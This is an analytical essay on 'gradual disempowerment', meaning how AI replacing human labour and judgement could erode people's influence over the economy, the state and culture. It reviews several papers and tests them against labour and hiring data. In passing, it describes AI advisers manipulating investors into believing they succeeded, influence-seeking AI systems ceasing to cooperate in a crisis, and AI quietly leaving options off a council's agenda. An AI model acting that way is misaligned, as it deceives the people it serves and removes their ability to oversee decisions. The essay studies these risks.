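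### Why institutions serve people

80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* breaks the argument into six claims:

1. Large systems such as economies and governments roughly serve human interests.
2. They do so because people vote and choose what to buy, and also because the systems run on human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, the systems will serve people less well.
4. AI will win important roles partly because it pursues the aims it is given more ruthlessly than people do, which makes the problem worse.
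5. When one system stops serving people, others become more likely to follow.
6. People could therefore lose their influence, perhaps permanently, and in the extreme case die out.

The first claim is about average outcomes. Governments start wars and factories poison rivers, but over the past few centuries the human population has grown, and people have become richer and lived longer.

The second claim contains the paper's main idea, that people have two kinds of control. People exercise explicit control on purpose, by voting or choosing one product over another. Implicit control exists because institutions need people. A factory owner who doesn't care about the workers still needs them healthy enough to work and willing to turn up, so the owner has a reason to pay them and treat them tolerably. Nobody designed this safeguard, and it disappears when the owner can run the factory without workers.

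History only partly supports the idea. Plantation owners depended completely on enslaved people, who had almost no influence over them, so being needed doesn't guarantee influence. It isn't always necessary either, since pensioners do little paid work but have a lot of political influence in most democracies. But pensioners have relatives who work, and workers expect to grow old themselves. No society has yet had to look after a population in which hardly anyone's work was needed.

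### The economy

CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* illustrates the economic pressure with a hammer company. Its owner likes the staff and has known their families for years. Then a competitor buys robots and AI agents that make hammers faster and more cheaply, and most customers want the cheapest hammer. The owner has to lay off the staff or go out of business.

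The pressure remains strong even after the owner has replaced most of the staff. Suppose an AI system does an employee's job for a fifth of the wage. One company spends $5,000 a month on one employee and another $5,000 on five AI systems. A rival spends the same $10,000 on ten AI systems. The rival gets ten workers' output instead of six, so its labour cost per hammer is 40% lower.

Workers replaced by earlier machines could usually move to jobs that machines couldn't do. Kulveit and colleagues consider AI that can do nearly all jobs, including any new ones. Workers would then lose the implicit control they have through the power to strike or resign. They would also lose some of their explicit control as consumers, because each dollar they spend acts as a vote on what companies make. If wages shrink, companies have less reason to make what wage earners want and more reason to sell to each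 other.

80,000 Hours describes how the handover might feel to those in charge. A financial firm that adopts AI traders does better than its rivals, so its managers experience success at first. Later, the board might try to change direction against the advice of its AI systems and see the share price fall because the AI had the better strategy. The board could still overrule the AI, but the company would lose money each time.

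### The state

A state needs people to pay taxes, fight its wars, enforce its laws and run its offices. This gives citizens leverage even between elections. In August 1991, for example, an attempted coup in the Soviet Union collapsed after troops declined to storm the Russian parliament. An automated army would refuse such an order only if someone had designed it to.

A similar calculation applies to taxes. Suppose a government collects 100 units of revenue, 80 of them from wages. A strike that halves wage taxes costs it 40% of its revenue. If the government later collects 300 units, mostly from AI companies, and only 10 come from wages, the same strike costs it less than 2%. Elections might continue, but a government that ignored the results would lose less revenue if workers went on strike in protest.

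Military competition could push states in this direction even if their leaders disliked it. As CBS News points out, an army that relies on human decisions would be slower than one that doesn't, and its soldiers need food and rest. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI could give states unprecedented influence over culture and behaviour, making it harder for citizens to organise against them.

Kulveit compares such states to today's oil states, which he told CBS News tend to be authoritarian because they don't depend on taxes from most of their citizens. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call a similar incentive the "intelligence curse". Saudi Arabia fits the comparison well, since its citizens pay no income tax on their salaries and receive generous public benefits but don't elect a national legislature. Norway, however, was already a stable democracy when it found oil and remained one, which suggests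 that democracies with strong institutions could survive a loss of dependence on taxpayers. Political scientists still dispute how much oil contributes to authoritarian rule. Even oil states still need human soldiers and officials, so the comparison doesn't test the whole argument.

### Culture

Culture also depends on people, who create stories, songs and political ideas, choose which ones to pass on, and live with the results. An idea that badly harms the people who hold it tends to spread less, because they abandon it or die. This effect is weak (smoking was fashionable for decades). If AI systems write most of what people read and recommend it to them, ideas can spread because they keep people's attention, even if they harm the people who believe them.

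80,000 Hours gives the example of media companies that use AI to make increasingly addictive content. The companies only want to entertain, but their methods change what people prefer and could eventually shape election results. People would appear to have explicit control because they would still choose what to watch, but AI would have helped form the tastes behind their choices.

This part of the argument seems weaker than the parts about work and taxes. A company can make hammers without workers, but entertainment still needs an audience, and people can reject media they come to distrust. Critics of the paper also doubt that AI-made content would deceive nearly everyone about the state of the world. The wider argument, though, only requires media to divide people enough to prevent them from acting together.

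### How loss in one system speeds loss in the others

People who lost ground in the economy would normally turn to the state for help, for instance by voting for a tax on AI companies. But those companies would have grown rich by replacing workers, and could spend some of the money on lobbying and media that favour automation. A government that depended on them for revenue would also hesitate to restrict them. Culture matters too, because voters who have come to trust AI systems more than politicians may not want restrictions.

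An example with invented numbers shows how much these links could matter. If people lose 2% of their remaining influence over each of the three systems every year, they keep 82% of it after ten years and 55% after 30. If every ten percentage points of influence they have lost in the other systems also add one percentage point to the yearly loss, they keep 73% after ten years. The two cases would be hard to tell apart in that first decade, but after 30 years people keep only 14% in the second case.

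The links could also work in the opposite direction. Millions of people who had lost their jobs would still have votes and might use them to slow automation, so losing economic power could increase people's control over the state. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the harmful links would dominate, but they don't measure either kind. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises this scenario and a similar one on sociological grounds.

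### Why the loss might be permanent

Kulveit and colleagues describe the loss of influence as "effectively irreversible". One reason is that people forget how to do what AI does for them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a similar process, in which AI-managed businesses set a pace that only more AI can match and people lose the skills they would need to regain control. The AI researcher Margaret Mitchell, quoted by CBS News, asks what happens when such a system fails and nobody is left who can repair it.

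People would also lose the means to force change. A strike accomplishes nothing if nobody needs the strikers' labor, and a protest is less threatening to a government with automated police. Even a government that wanted to restore human control might find that hospitals and food supplies could not run without the systems it wanted to switch off.

However, dependence can be hard to escape without being permanent. Modern cities depend completely on electricity, but people still decide how to generate it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment, that people have lost meaningful influence and that they will never again have a realistic way to restore it. People can relearn skills and rewrite laws, so some critics of slow-loss scenarios argue that only AI systems that actively resist could make the loss permanent. If so, gradual disempowerment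 would be a path to an AI takeover rather than an alternative to one. One of the paper's authors has said he is interested in gradual disempowerment partly because he thinks it makes a takeover more likely.

### Richer and less powerful

People can lose influence while becoming richer. This disempowerment is relative, but it becomes absolute if they can't meet their own needs. Which of these happens depends largely on how fast the economy grows as AI replaces workers.

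Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and workers receive 60% of them. AI then takes over most of the work, and the workers' share falls to 10%.

| | Output | Labour's share | Labour income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Output quadruples | 400 | 10% | 40 |
| Output grows sixfold | 600 | 10% | 60 |
| Output grows eightfold | 800 | 10% | 80 |

When the share of spending that workers direct falls from 60% to 10%, workers end up a third poorer than before if output quadruples, but a third richer if it grows eightfold. In both cases, they become less important to employers and tax collectors.

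Because labour's share has fallen to a sixth of what it was, output must grow sixfold before workers earn as much as they did originally. That takes 90 years at 2% annual growth, 37 years at 5%, and 19 years at 10%. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected the 5% rate for 2050 if AI progress was rapid. If labour's share fell to 10% over 20 years while the economy grew by 5% a year, labour income would drop from 60 to about 27. Wage earners therefore do worst when growth is slow and automation is fast.

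People can also become worse off in absolute terms while their average income rises, because they need land and energy that AI also uses. Suppose basic needs took 30 of the original 60 units of labour income. If competition from AI companies made them four times as expensive relative to other goods, they would cost 120, and even an income of 80 would not cover them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that losing influence could lead to human extinction in this way, since a fully automated economy could use the resources people need to live for something else.

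Critics find this last step hard to believe. By one rough estimate, feeding everyone takes only about 1% of world output, and that share would fall as the economy grew. A few people who still had some influence could easily pay for it. Others reply that food alone is a low standard, but the estimate does show that extinction would require an almost total loss of influence.

Whether a purely relative loss would be a disaster depends partly on one's values. 80,000 Hours mentions a possible future in which benevolent AI runs society expertly and people are happy, and suggests that humanity might one day choose to hand the future to AI systems it considered worthy successors. It worries that people might instead hand over control unintentionally, in a way few would endorse.

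### Two earlier versions

Paul Christiano described a slow loss of control before Kulveit and colleagues did. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he argued that AI would make it much easier to pursue goals that people can measure than goals they actually care about. For example, police forces could reduce the number of reported crimes by suppressing complaints. Investors would own shares in ever more profitable companies and try to do something useful with the money, but their advisers would manipulate them into thinking they had succeeded. There might be no moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, because for a while people really would be getting richer. Christiano also described a sudden failure, in which AI systems that seek influence stop cooperating during a crisis.

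Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) emphasised competition. In its "production web" story, automated companies trade mostly with one another and sell people very cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that the companies are harming anyone. The companies eventually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need to survive. Critch told the story three times, changing which jobs AI took first and whether banks kept up, and it ended the same way each time. He concluded that fixing a particular company or AI system might not help, because competition would lead another to take its place.

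Christiano described what happens if developers fail to make AI do what its users intend. Kulveit and colleagues claim that people could be disempowered even if developers succeed. They also explain in more detail why institutions serve people, and extend the argument to culture.

### Would aligned AI protect its users?

Many AI safety researchers doubt that people would lose power if their AI systems were truly aligned with them. A shareholder could ask an AI adviser what would happen under a proposed way of running the company, and vote against it if the adviser said shareholders would lose control. Better still, each person could have an AI representative that looked after their interests in every negotiation, working as fast as everyone else's AI. These researchers are disputing the claim that institutions will serve people less well once AI does the work. A co-author has acknowledged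 that the paper doesn't directly address this objection.

The paper's defenders reply that aligned AI might not be aligned with ordinary people, because companies and governments build and deploy most AI systems and can be expected to align them with their own aims. An AI system might tell a citizen that ordinary people were losing influence and that only a major reform of government would stop it, then refuse to help because its operators forbid it to assist political resistance. Even an AI aligned with its user's wishes might not help, because people might ask for the wrong things. Someone who would rather not have their beliefs questioned, for example, could get an AI that never questions them.

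Partial success may not be enough either. If only half the world's leaders let their AI systems negotiate a treaty to limit automation, the race would continue.

Kulveit and colleagues also disagree with optimists about how much a group loses by keeping people in charge. In a simple example, two rival groups start with equal resources. One lets AI do whatever makes the group strongest, while the other also requires that its people stay in charge. If that requirement takes 10% of the cautious group's resources once, its share of the total falls from 50% to 47% and stays there. If it instead reduces the group's annual growth from 30% to 25%, its share falls to 40% after ten years and 12% after 50. Optimists expect the loss to be mostly a one-time loss, because after researchers have solved alignment, an AI can compete as hard as any other and still let its owners decide what to do with the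 proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and states to keep finding ways to gain an advantage by checking their AI less.

The objection works well against the claim that all of humanity would lose power, because heads of government and large shareholders have strong reasons to keep AI loyal to them and would probably notice if it weren't. It is less reassuring for everyone else. If a few hundred people controlled all the AI, most people would still have lost their influence, even though this is not the scenario in the paper.

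### Ownership and law

One objection to the claim that people's influence depends on institutions needing their participation is that people don't get all their power from work. If AI does everything, its owners still receive the profits, and most shareholders already know very little about how their companies operate. An automated company could be as efficient as any other and still pay its shareholders, who could spend the money as they liked. Governments could also tax the profits and distribute the money.

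Ownership would protect incomes better than wages would, but ownership is very unequal. To extend the earlier example, suppose the poorer half of the population earns a quarter of all wages and owns 2% of capital. At the start it receives 15 units from work and 0.8 from capital, or about 16% of output. After AI takes over and output grows eightfold, it receives 20 from work and 14.4 from capital. Its income has more than doubled, but its share of output has fallen to about 4%.

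Laws could change these numbers, for example by giving every citizen shares in AI companies. However, *Position* (2026), a separate paper with a similar title that proposes a tax on AI, argues that governments must pass such laws while they still need their citizens. It cites oil states as a warning, claiming that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where governments have shared enough oil money to keep most citizens fairly comfortable. Those two countries are better examples of relative disempowerment.

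Property rights also depend on a state that enforces them. If officials no longer understood the systems that kept the records and ran the courts, an owner might have a legal claim but little means of enforcing it. Another danger is that states might give AI systems legal rights, including the right to own property. One co-author thinks this protection would start to break down first.

Critics accept that all this could happen but question how it would. No one has yet explained convincingly how shareholders, taxpayers and corrupt politicians could all lose their money to AI systems that no one controls, without any of them preventing it. Without such an explanation, ownership seems likely to keep some people powerful. The paper's case that people could lose power is much stronger for those who have little besides their wages and their vote.

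### Could states act in time?

One objection to the scenario is that governments could agree to limit automation once it began to harm people. They have done something similar before, most successfully in 1987, when they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Such an agreement would be evidence against two of the scenario's claims, that competition forces everyone to replace people and that the loss becomes irreversible.

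A country that acted alone would be at a serious disadvantage. If its economy grew by 3% a year while economies that started at the same size grew by 5%, it would be only 56% of their size after 30 years. Christiano expected that states that slowed down would "rapidly fall behind economically and militarily". In one version of Critch's story, countries with loose rules attract the automated companies and prosper, and stricter countries then relax their rules or lose their importance.

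An agreement among all the major powers would remove this penalty, but each would have to trust the others to keep to it. The ozone treaty is only a partly encouraging precedent, because industry could develop affordable substitutes for the chemicals and banning them didn't give any country's rivals a military advantage.

The harm may also become obvious too late. For years, the main signs of gradual disempowerment could be cheap goods, rising share prices and efficient public services. By the time most people wanted to change course, they might have lost the power to do so. But job losses are easy to notice and voters resent them, so governments could well act on those while people still had plenty of influence. Slow changes in who makes decisions inside companies and ministries would attract less attention.

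Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, but they suggest partial measures, such as tracking how much influence people and AI have in each system, requiring human oversight and taxing revenue from AI. These measures would make little sense if states could never resist competition, so they evidently see coordination as difficult but not hopeless.

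### What a forecaster would still need

The paper gives no date, rate or probability for the loss of human influence it describes, so someone who accepted the whole argument could still expect the process to take ten years or a hundred. 80,000 Hours thinks the problem is potentially very important but is "very uncertain" about how likely the various scenarios are.

AGI timelines estimate when AI will be able to replace people, but the scenario begins when institutions actually replace them. A forecaster would also need to estimate how quickly companies and governments would hand over work to AI, how strongly a loss of human influence in one system would affect the others, and how much influence people would need to keep to recover the rest.

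Even a rough probability for the whole argument would depend heavily on judgement. If each of the six claims had a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the argument would have a 53% chance of being true. At 80% each, the chance would be 26%. These figures are only illustrations, and the claims don't deserve equal confidence. The claim that institutions have roughly served people so far is easy to accept, but the claim that people could never recover their influence is the hardest to support, because no modern society has gone through anything like the process Kulveit and colleagues describe.

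## Three other accounts of gradual loss of control

In the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, institutions keep working but stop serving people. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a future in which institutions stop working altogether. Two later accounts explain why powerful people might stop investing in everyone else, and how AI could take over group decisions while people still vote. None of these accounts depends on an AI system plotting against its makers.

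### Small harms and a final shock

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, contrasts two routes to catastrophe. On the "decisive" view, a superintelligent system suddenly causes human extinction or a permanent decline. On her "accumulative" view, many moderate harms weaken society over the years, until a shock it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. She compares the process to climate change, in which each emission seems minor.

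Her "perfect storm" thought experiment is set in 2040 and is called MISTER, for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made reasoned public debate nearly impossible. Criminals hijack household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories design pathogens with AI's help. Democracies as well as dictatorships watch their citizens constantly, so people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and companies have resisted the taxes that a basic income would require. The richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth.

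The collapse begins when an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets, which AI had already made unstable, crash during the blackouts, and people riot. Years of disinformation have left them too distrustful to cooperate. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks had made only minor errors before, but now they fail more often. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

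A simple calculation shows how moderate harms could add up to this. Suppose a shock has a 10% chance of bringing down each of five essential systems. If they fail independently, the chance of losing all five is 1 in 100,000. If years of damage raise each chance to 30%, the chance of losing all five rises to about 1 in 400. Suppose instead that one of the five is the power grid and the other four depend on it, so that each has an 80% chance of failing once the grid has failed. The chance of losing all five is then about 4% before the damage and 12% after it.

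In this example, the links between systems increase the risk far more than the accumulated damage does. Hospitals and banks depended on electricity long before AI, so AI may not be the main source of the danger, although it could strengthen the links if many industries relied on the same model. Making essential systems less dependent on one another might help more than preventing any single harm on Kasirzadeh's list.

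The permanence of the collapse is the hardest part to accept, because past civilisations have fallen without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. The pandemic shows how fast a crisis can spread, but it doesn't show that people can't recover from one, and most economies did recover within a few years. Her scenario doesn't explain why the survivors of the wars could never rebuild.

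She also considers the objection that the process is too complex to predict, and answers that complexity is a reason for more monitoring. She proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share their data, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. The time axis of her diagram has no units, and the figures for 2040 illustrate a scenario rather than predict one. A collapse would be much easier to date than gradual disempowerment, but only after it had happened. AGI timelines are a poor guide to when a collapse might come, because it doesn't require AGI.

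### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) starts with the chief executive of an ordinary company, who in 2030 can buy an AI system that is 20% faster and 10% better than any junior employee. It costs $10,000 a year, a saving of at least 80%. Drago and Laine expect most companies to stop hiring junior staff before they fire anyone. A recession or a bad set of results then prompts layoffs, and each new generation of AI replaces a higher level of management. Some boards eventually replace the chief executive too.

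Drago and Laine call this last stage their most speculative, and think long-range planning, taste and local knowledge might give human executives an advantage for years. They expect AI to replace office workers first, because robotics is further behind, and they accept that regulation, unions and sceptical managers could slow the process. But they doubt that new jobs would keep wages up. One argument they cite is that competition from AI, which doesn't need to eat, could push wages below what a person needs to survive.

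The "curse" is the resulting change in the incentives of the people in charge. Drago and Laine, like Kulveit, compare income from AI to income from oil, and argue that AI income would leave governments and companies with little reason to invest in ordinary people. Suppose a government that cares only about revenue can spend $10,000 on training a citizen, who then produces an extra $50,000 over a career. At a tax rate of 30%, the government gets $15,000 back. If AI reduces the extra output to $20,000, the government gets back only $6,000, which is less than the training costs, so it stops paying for it.

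Some resource-rich states have escaped the curse, and not all of them were established democracies like Norway. Botswana was one of the world's poorest countries when it became independent in 1966, a year before geologists discovered its diamonds. Its governments spent much of the diamond income on schools, roads and clinics, and held regular elections. In 2024, during a slump in diamond sales, voters removed the party that had governed since independence, and it gave up power peacefully. Botswana's citizens have kept their political influence, but the country is still one of the most unequal in the world and has very high unemployment.

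Neither Norway nor Botswana shows what happens when people's work is worth almost nothing. Norway saves its oil income in a fund and spends only a small part of it each year, so its budget still depends mostly on taxes from the rest of the economy. Botswana needs people to run its mines and ministries. AI could therefore produce a worse resource curse than oil or diamonds do.

In other ways the analogy exaggerates the danger. Some of the harm oil does has little to do with rulers' incentives. Sudden changes in its price disrupt budgets, and large exports push up the currency, which makes it harder for other industries to sell abroad. AI might not cause either problem. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, also had elections and independent courts long before it had AI, which makes it more like Norway than a new oil state.

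The record of resource-rich states therefore suggests that institutions that existed before the resource money can still make a government invest in people. Payments to citizens are less secure than those institutions. Alaska has given its residents a share of its oil fund's earnings since 1982, but the governor halved the payment in 2016 when the state ran short of money.

Drago and Laine also think people can break the curse. They want developers to build defences against AI catastrophes, partly because fear of those catastrophes gives governments a reason to centralise control of AI. They also want ordinary people to own and use AI themselves, and democratic institutions to become more responsive before the incentives change. Their forecast is conditional, since it applies only "if we do nothing".

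### The silent consensus

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, believes many people in AI expect such an outcome but rarely say so. He called this expectation the "silent consensus" in a Harvard lecture in autumn 2026, which he adapted for his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He describes the same competitive pressure as Kulveit and colleagues, in which companies do better once their human managers stop managing. If this happens throughout the economy, people lose their "primacy" over it, and later over government too.

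Ball describes a consensus that this is inevitable, or at least that nobody can think of a convincing alternative. Some who hold this view expect a good result, because kind and wise machines would look after everyone, while others dread it. Ball offers no survey of how common the view is, so his account is best read as a well-placed insider's impression.

One objection is that people can't lose control of the world, because nobody controls it today. Ball agrees that no "we" decides what happens, but he distinguishes control from primacy. People as a whole have primacy because no other species seriously competes with them for resources, even though no person or group is in charge.

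Ball rejects the silent consensus and says the technology industry has plenty of visions for new machines but lacks a positive vision for institutions. He bases his case on history and individual rights. People built the civilisation that AI learned from, and a citizen doesn't lose their standing because a neighbour has better judgement. He doesn't want the positive vision to depend on the idea that AI is a mere tool without real understanding, since AI is making progress on problems that have defeated people for decades.

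This is a reason for people to keep their authority, but it doesn't remove the competitive pressure on a company that keeps its human managers. Any institutional answer would have to bind competitors too, for instance through a law that requires people to make certain decisions. Regulators would then need a way to tell whether people were really making them.

### A model of who decides

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, by RAND researchers Moon and Boudreaux (2026), uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. A coalition is decisive over two options if the group always chooses the first when every member of the coalition prefers it, regardless of what everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it being decisive. On a committee of five that decides by majority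 vote, any three members form a minimal coalition, so there are ten of them.

Moon and Boudreaux propose to measure how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them. They identify three ways these can change at people's expense. The simplest is disenfranchisement, in which fewer people take part. If the committee shrinks to three people, any two can decide, and if it shrinks to one, that person decides everything. An example from The Washington Stand, a conservative news site, is a bank whose algorithm approves or refuses loans while a person still signs the form.

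AI can also gain seats of its own, which Moon and Boudreaux call AI enfranchisement. The table shows how the ten minimal coalitions on the committee of five change as AI systems replace people.

| Members | Only people | Mixed | Only AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 people, 1 AI | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 people, 2 AIs | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 people, 3 AIs | 0 | 9 | 1 |

The number and size of the minimal coalitions never change, so the loss shows only in who belongs to them. Once AIs hold three seats, people can no longer decide anything by themselves. People are already weak when AIs hold two seats, because the AIs need only one human ally to win, while the three people must all agree to win without them. If both AIs are copies of the same model, they will probably vote together often.

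The model also has a formal end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Moon and Boudreaux suggest treating this as the point of irreversibility and tracking how far away it is. Reaching it doesn't by itself show that people have lost control, because five people who decide everything unanimously also have just one minimal coalition, made up of all five. The end state can also come too late to be a useful warning. In the table, people lose the power to decide alone while there are still ten minimal coalitions.

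Moon and Boudreaux therefore also recommend minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic government, military decisions and critical infrastructure. The right level would depend on what makes decisions in each area legitimate and reversible. On the committee, one natural minimum is three people, because fewer than three cannot win on their own.

### When people cast every vote

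Participation rules wouldn't prevent the third mechanism, agenda control, in which AI casts no vote but chooses what people vote on. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls it the most subtle of the three, because people never learn about the options that AI leaves out. Suppose a council of three people has to decide how to use a piece of land.

| Councillor | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
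|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Park | Housing | Car park |
| Ben | Housing | Car park | Park |
| Carla | Car park | Park | Housing |

By two votes to one, a council prefers a park to housing, housing to a car park, and the car park to the park. It votes on two options first, then chooses between the winner and the third. An AI assistant sets the order of the votes, and whichever option it saves until last wins. For example, if the first vote is between housing and the car park, housing wins and then loses to the park. If the councillors anticipated the second vote and voted strategically, the order would still determine the result, but each order would produce a different winner than it does without strategic voting.

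The order matters only because the council's preferences go round in a circle. If one option could beat both of the others, it would win in any order. The power to leave an option out is more general. Suppose all three councillors would have liked a clinic best, but the assistant judged it too expensive and didn't list it. They can't choose the clinic, and they may never find out that it was possible.

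Any two councillors can still decide between the listed options, so the measures based on coalitions would show no loss of human control. The loss appears only if the analyst also counts the options that never reached the council, which someone has to discover first. Clerks and committee chairs have always had the power to leave options out. But a council can question its clerk, and neighbouring councils employ different clerks, whereas thousands of councils might use the same AI model and miss the same options.

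Because lost influence may be hard to recover, Moon and Boudreaux want organisations to check in advance whether they could restore human decision-making. Boudreaux told RAND that he and Moon are developing "agency audits" to assess how new models affect human decision-making. He also said that AI has increased his own agency in many ways, because he can now write apps and simulations he never expected to be able to make. People can therefore become more capable individually while losing collective influence, which may make that loss harder to notice.

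### Resistance and reinterpretation

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh underestimate how people would react. He objects that both accounts include only feedback that worsens the loss of control and leave out negative feedback, which would counteract it. For example, strikes, protests and new laws could slow automation once people began to suffer from it.

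Reactions also depend on how people interpret a technology, not just on its effects. If customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, their withdrawals can make it fail. Workers who blame AI for layoffs may likewise organise against it even if bad management was the cause. Ball's silent consensus could instead weaken opposition, since people who believe that losing their primacy is inevitable have little reason to resist.

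Jedlička expects serious conflict. He imagines "AI-loyalists", whose jobs depend on the AI industry, facing "anti-AI radicals", who have lost their jobs. He thinks today's workers may organise better than those in earlier waves of automation because many are highly skilled, and he cites the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on AI. Affection for AI could strengthen the AI-loyalists. He describes a study in which children bonded within days with robots that couldn't speak.

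Resistance didn't always work in his historical examples. The Luddites broke textile machines in England in 1811 and 1812, but the government sent in troops and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the machines spread anyway. Farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s had more success, because many farmers put off using the machines again for years.

Jedlička also expects AI to spread differently across countries, which makes a single worldwide decline less likely. The European Union's worker protections might soften job losses, and China's Communist Party could restrict how companies use AI. But a ruling party that tightly controlled AI wouldn't necessarily give ordinary citizens any more influence over their government.

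The original accounts partly address these criticisms. Kasirzadeh includes resistance, but in her account governments respond with more surveillance, which further weakens democracy. Her diagram allows for local recoveries, and in a footnote she asks how to recognise the point at which negative feedback can no longer contain the damage. The claim that she considers only reinforcing feedback is therefore exaggerated, although she never describes resistance succeeding. Kulveit and colleagues discuss revolt only briefly, as Jedlička notes, and assume that security forces with AI would keep it in check.

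In both accounts, AI would also influence what people believe, which answers the point about interpretation. This makes organised resistance harder but doesn't rule it out, since people also learn about layoffs from their own lives.

The effect of resistance depends on when it starts. We can add it to the earlier example of linked systems, in which people lose 2% of their remaining influence each year, plus one percentage point for every ten they have already lost. Let *L* be the fraction they have lost. Resistance requires a grievance, which grows with *L*, and enough remaining influence to act on it, which is 1 − *L*. Suppose the yearly rate of loss becomes

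0.02 + 0.1*L* − 0.25*L*(1 − *L*)

This is zero when *L* is 0.2 and again when it is 0.4. If people resist from the start, they lose about a fifth of their influence and the decline stops. If they wait until they have lost more than two-fifths, which would happen in the 14th year without resistance, they have too little influence left to stop it. Resistance that is a fifth weaker (0.2 instead of 0.25) slows the decline but never stops it, however early people start resisting.

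Jedlička is therefore right that leaving out resistance can change how a scenario ends, but people must also resist strongly and while they still have influence. His idea of a "social singularity" gives one reason they might act in time. He means a point when the expectation of advanced AI alone changes society enough to redirect how people develop or use it, possibly before it exists. People could then prevent disempowerment because it had been forecast.

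He accepts that governments might instead suppress an uprising and entrench the existing order for decades, and he doesn't specify the conditions under which resistance would succeed. He also thinks gradual disempowerment could proceed for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted it, so years without serious opposition would fit both his account and the ones he criticises.

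## Checking gradual disempowerment against evidence

Kulveit and colleagues propose ways to measure gradual disempowerment but give no date for it. For the economy, they suggest tracking labour's share of national income, AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes. For culture, they would measure how much of the most popular content comes from AI. For politics, they would measure how complex laws become and what role AI has in courts, policy and security forces. Boudreaux told RAND that he would watch how often people override AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks an AI system has authority over.

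Most of these measures would also change if AI were just a useful technology, so it matters where the two accounts differ.

| Indicator | If people are losing influence | If AI is an ordinary useful technology |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income | Keeps falling towards zero | Stays near its historical range |
| Young people's jobs | Disappear first, and older workers' jobs follow | Decline for a while, then recover as training adapts |
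| Companies' use of AI | Spreads, and AI takes over decisions | Spreads, and people keep the decisions |
| Overriding AI's advice | Becomes rare because people stop checking | Becomes rare because AI makes fewer mistakes |
| AI in government | Officials can't explain or reverse its decisions | Services improve, and officials can still reverse decisions |
| Content made by AI | Replaces what people read, watch and hear | Adds cheap material that few people choose |
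| Personal advice from AI | Replaces people's own judgement | Informs it, as a friend or a book would |

### Labour's share of income

Kulveit and colleagues say labour's share of US GDP has been around 60% for over a century. But a narrower official measure, covering businesses outside farming, fell from about 63% in 2000 to just under 54% in the third quarter of 2025, its lowest since the series began in 1947.

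Labour's share has fallen, as the scenario predicts, but most of the decline came before 2015, long before ChatGPT. Economists have blamed imports, older kinds of automation and the growth of very large companies that employ relatively few people. The decline has also been slow. At its average pace since 2000, labour's share would take more than a century to reach 10%.

The AI industry is still too small to have much effect on labour's share. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $100 billion, about 0.3% of US GDP. If every dollar of that paid for AI that replaced American workers at a fifth of their wages, the workers would lose $500 billion, or 1.6% of GDP. The true effect is probably much smaller, because many customers are abroad and many use AI to help their staff rather than replace them. We therefore can't yet use labour's share to distinguish the two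 accounts, but we could if AI revenue grew another tenfold.

### Jobs for young workers

Employment data give an earlier signal. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) analysed records from the payroll company ADP that cover millions of American workers up to June 2026. It found no evidence that AI had displaced workers across the whole economy. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

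A 19% gap could appear if employment fell by 11% in exposed occupations and rose by 10% in the others, so it doesn't mean that 19% of these young people lost their jobs. The gap has widened steadily since August 2025, when the team first reported it as 13%, although they have since changed their measure.

The pattern fits Drago and Laine's expectation that companies would stop hiring junior staff before they fired anyone. However, in *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) think remote work may be the real cause. Jobs that people can do from home are mostly done on a computer, so they are also the jobs most exposed to AI. Lambert and Schindler used data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the US, the UK, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When they looked at AI exposure alone, it seemed to reduce junior hiring. When they added remote work to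 the analysis, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

The timing also counts against AI as the only cause. The newsletter article *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that junior hiring began to decline in relative terms in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT's release. In a separate study described by Temple University (2026), the economist Joshua Mask found that new workers earned less in occupations suited to remote work, but found no consistent harm from AI exposure. Google economists have blamed interest rates instead, according to Fortune (2026).

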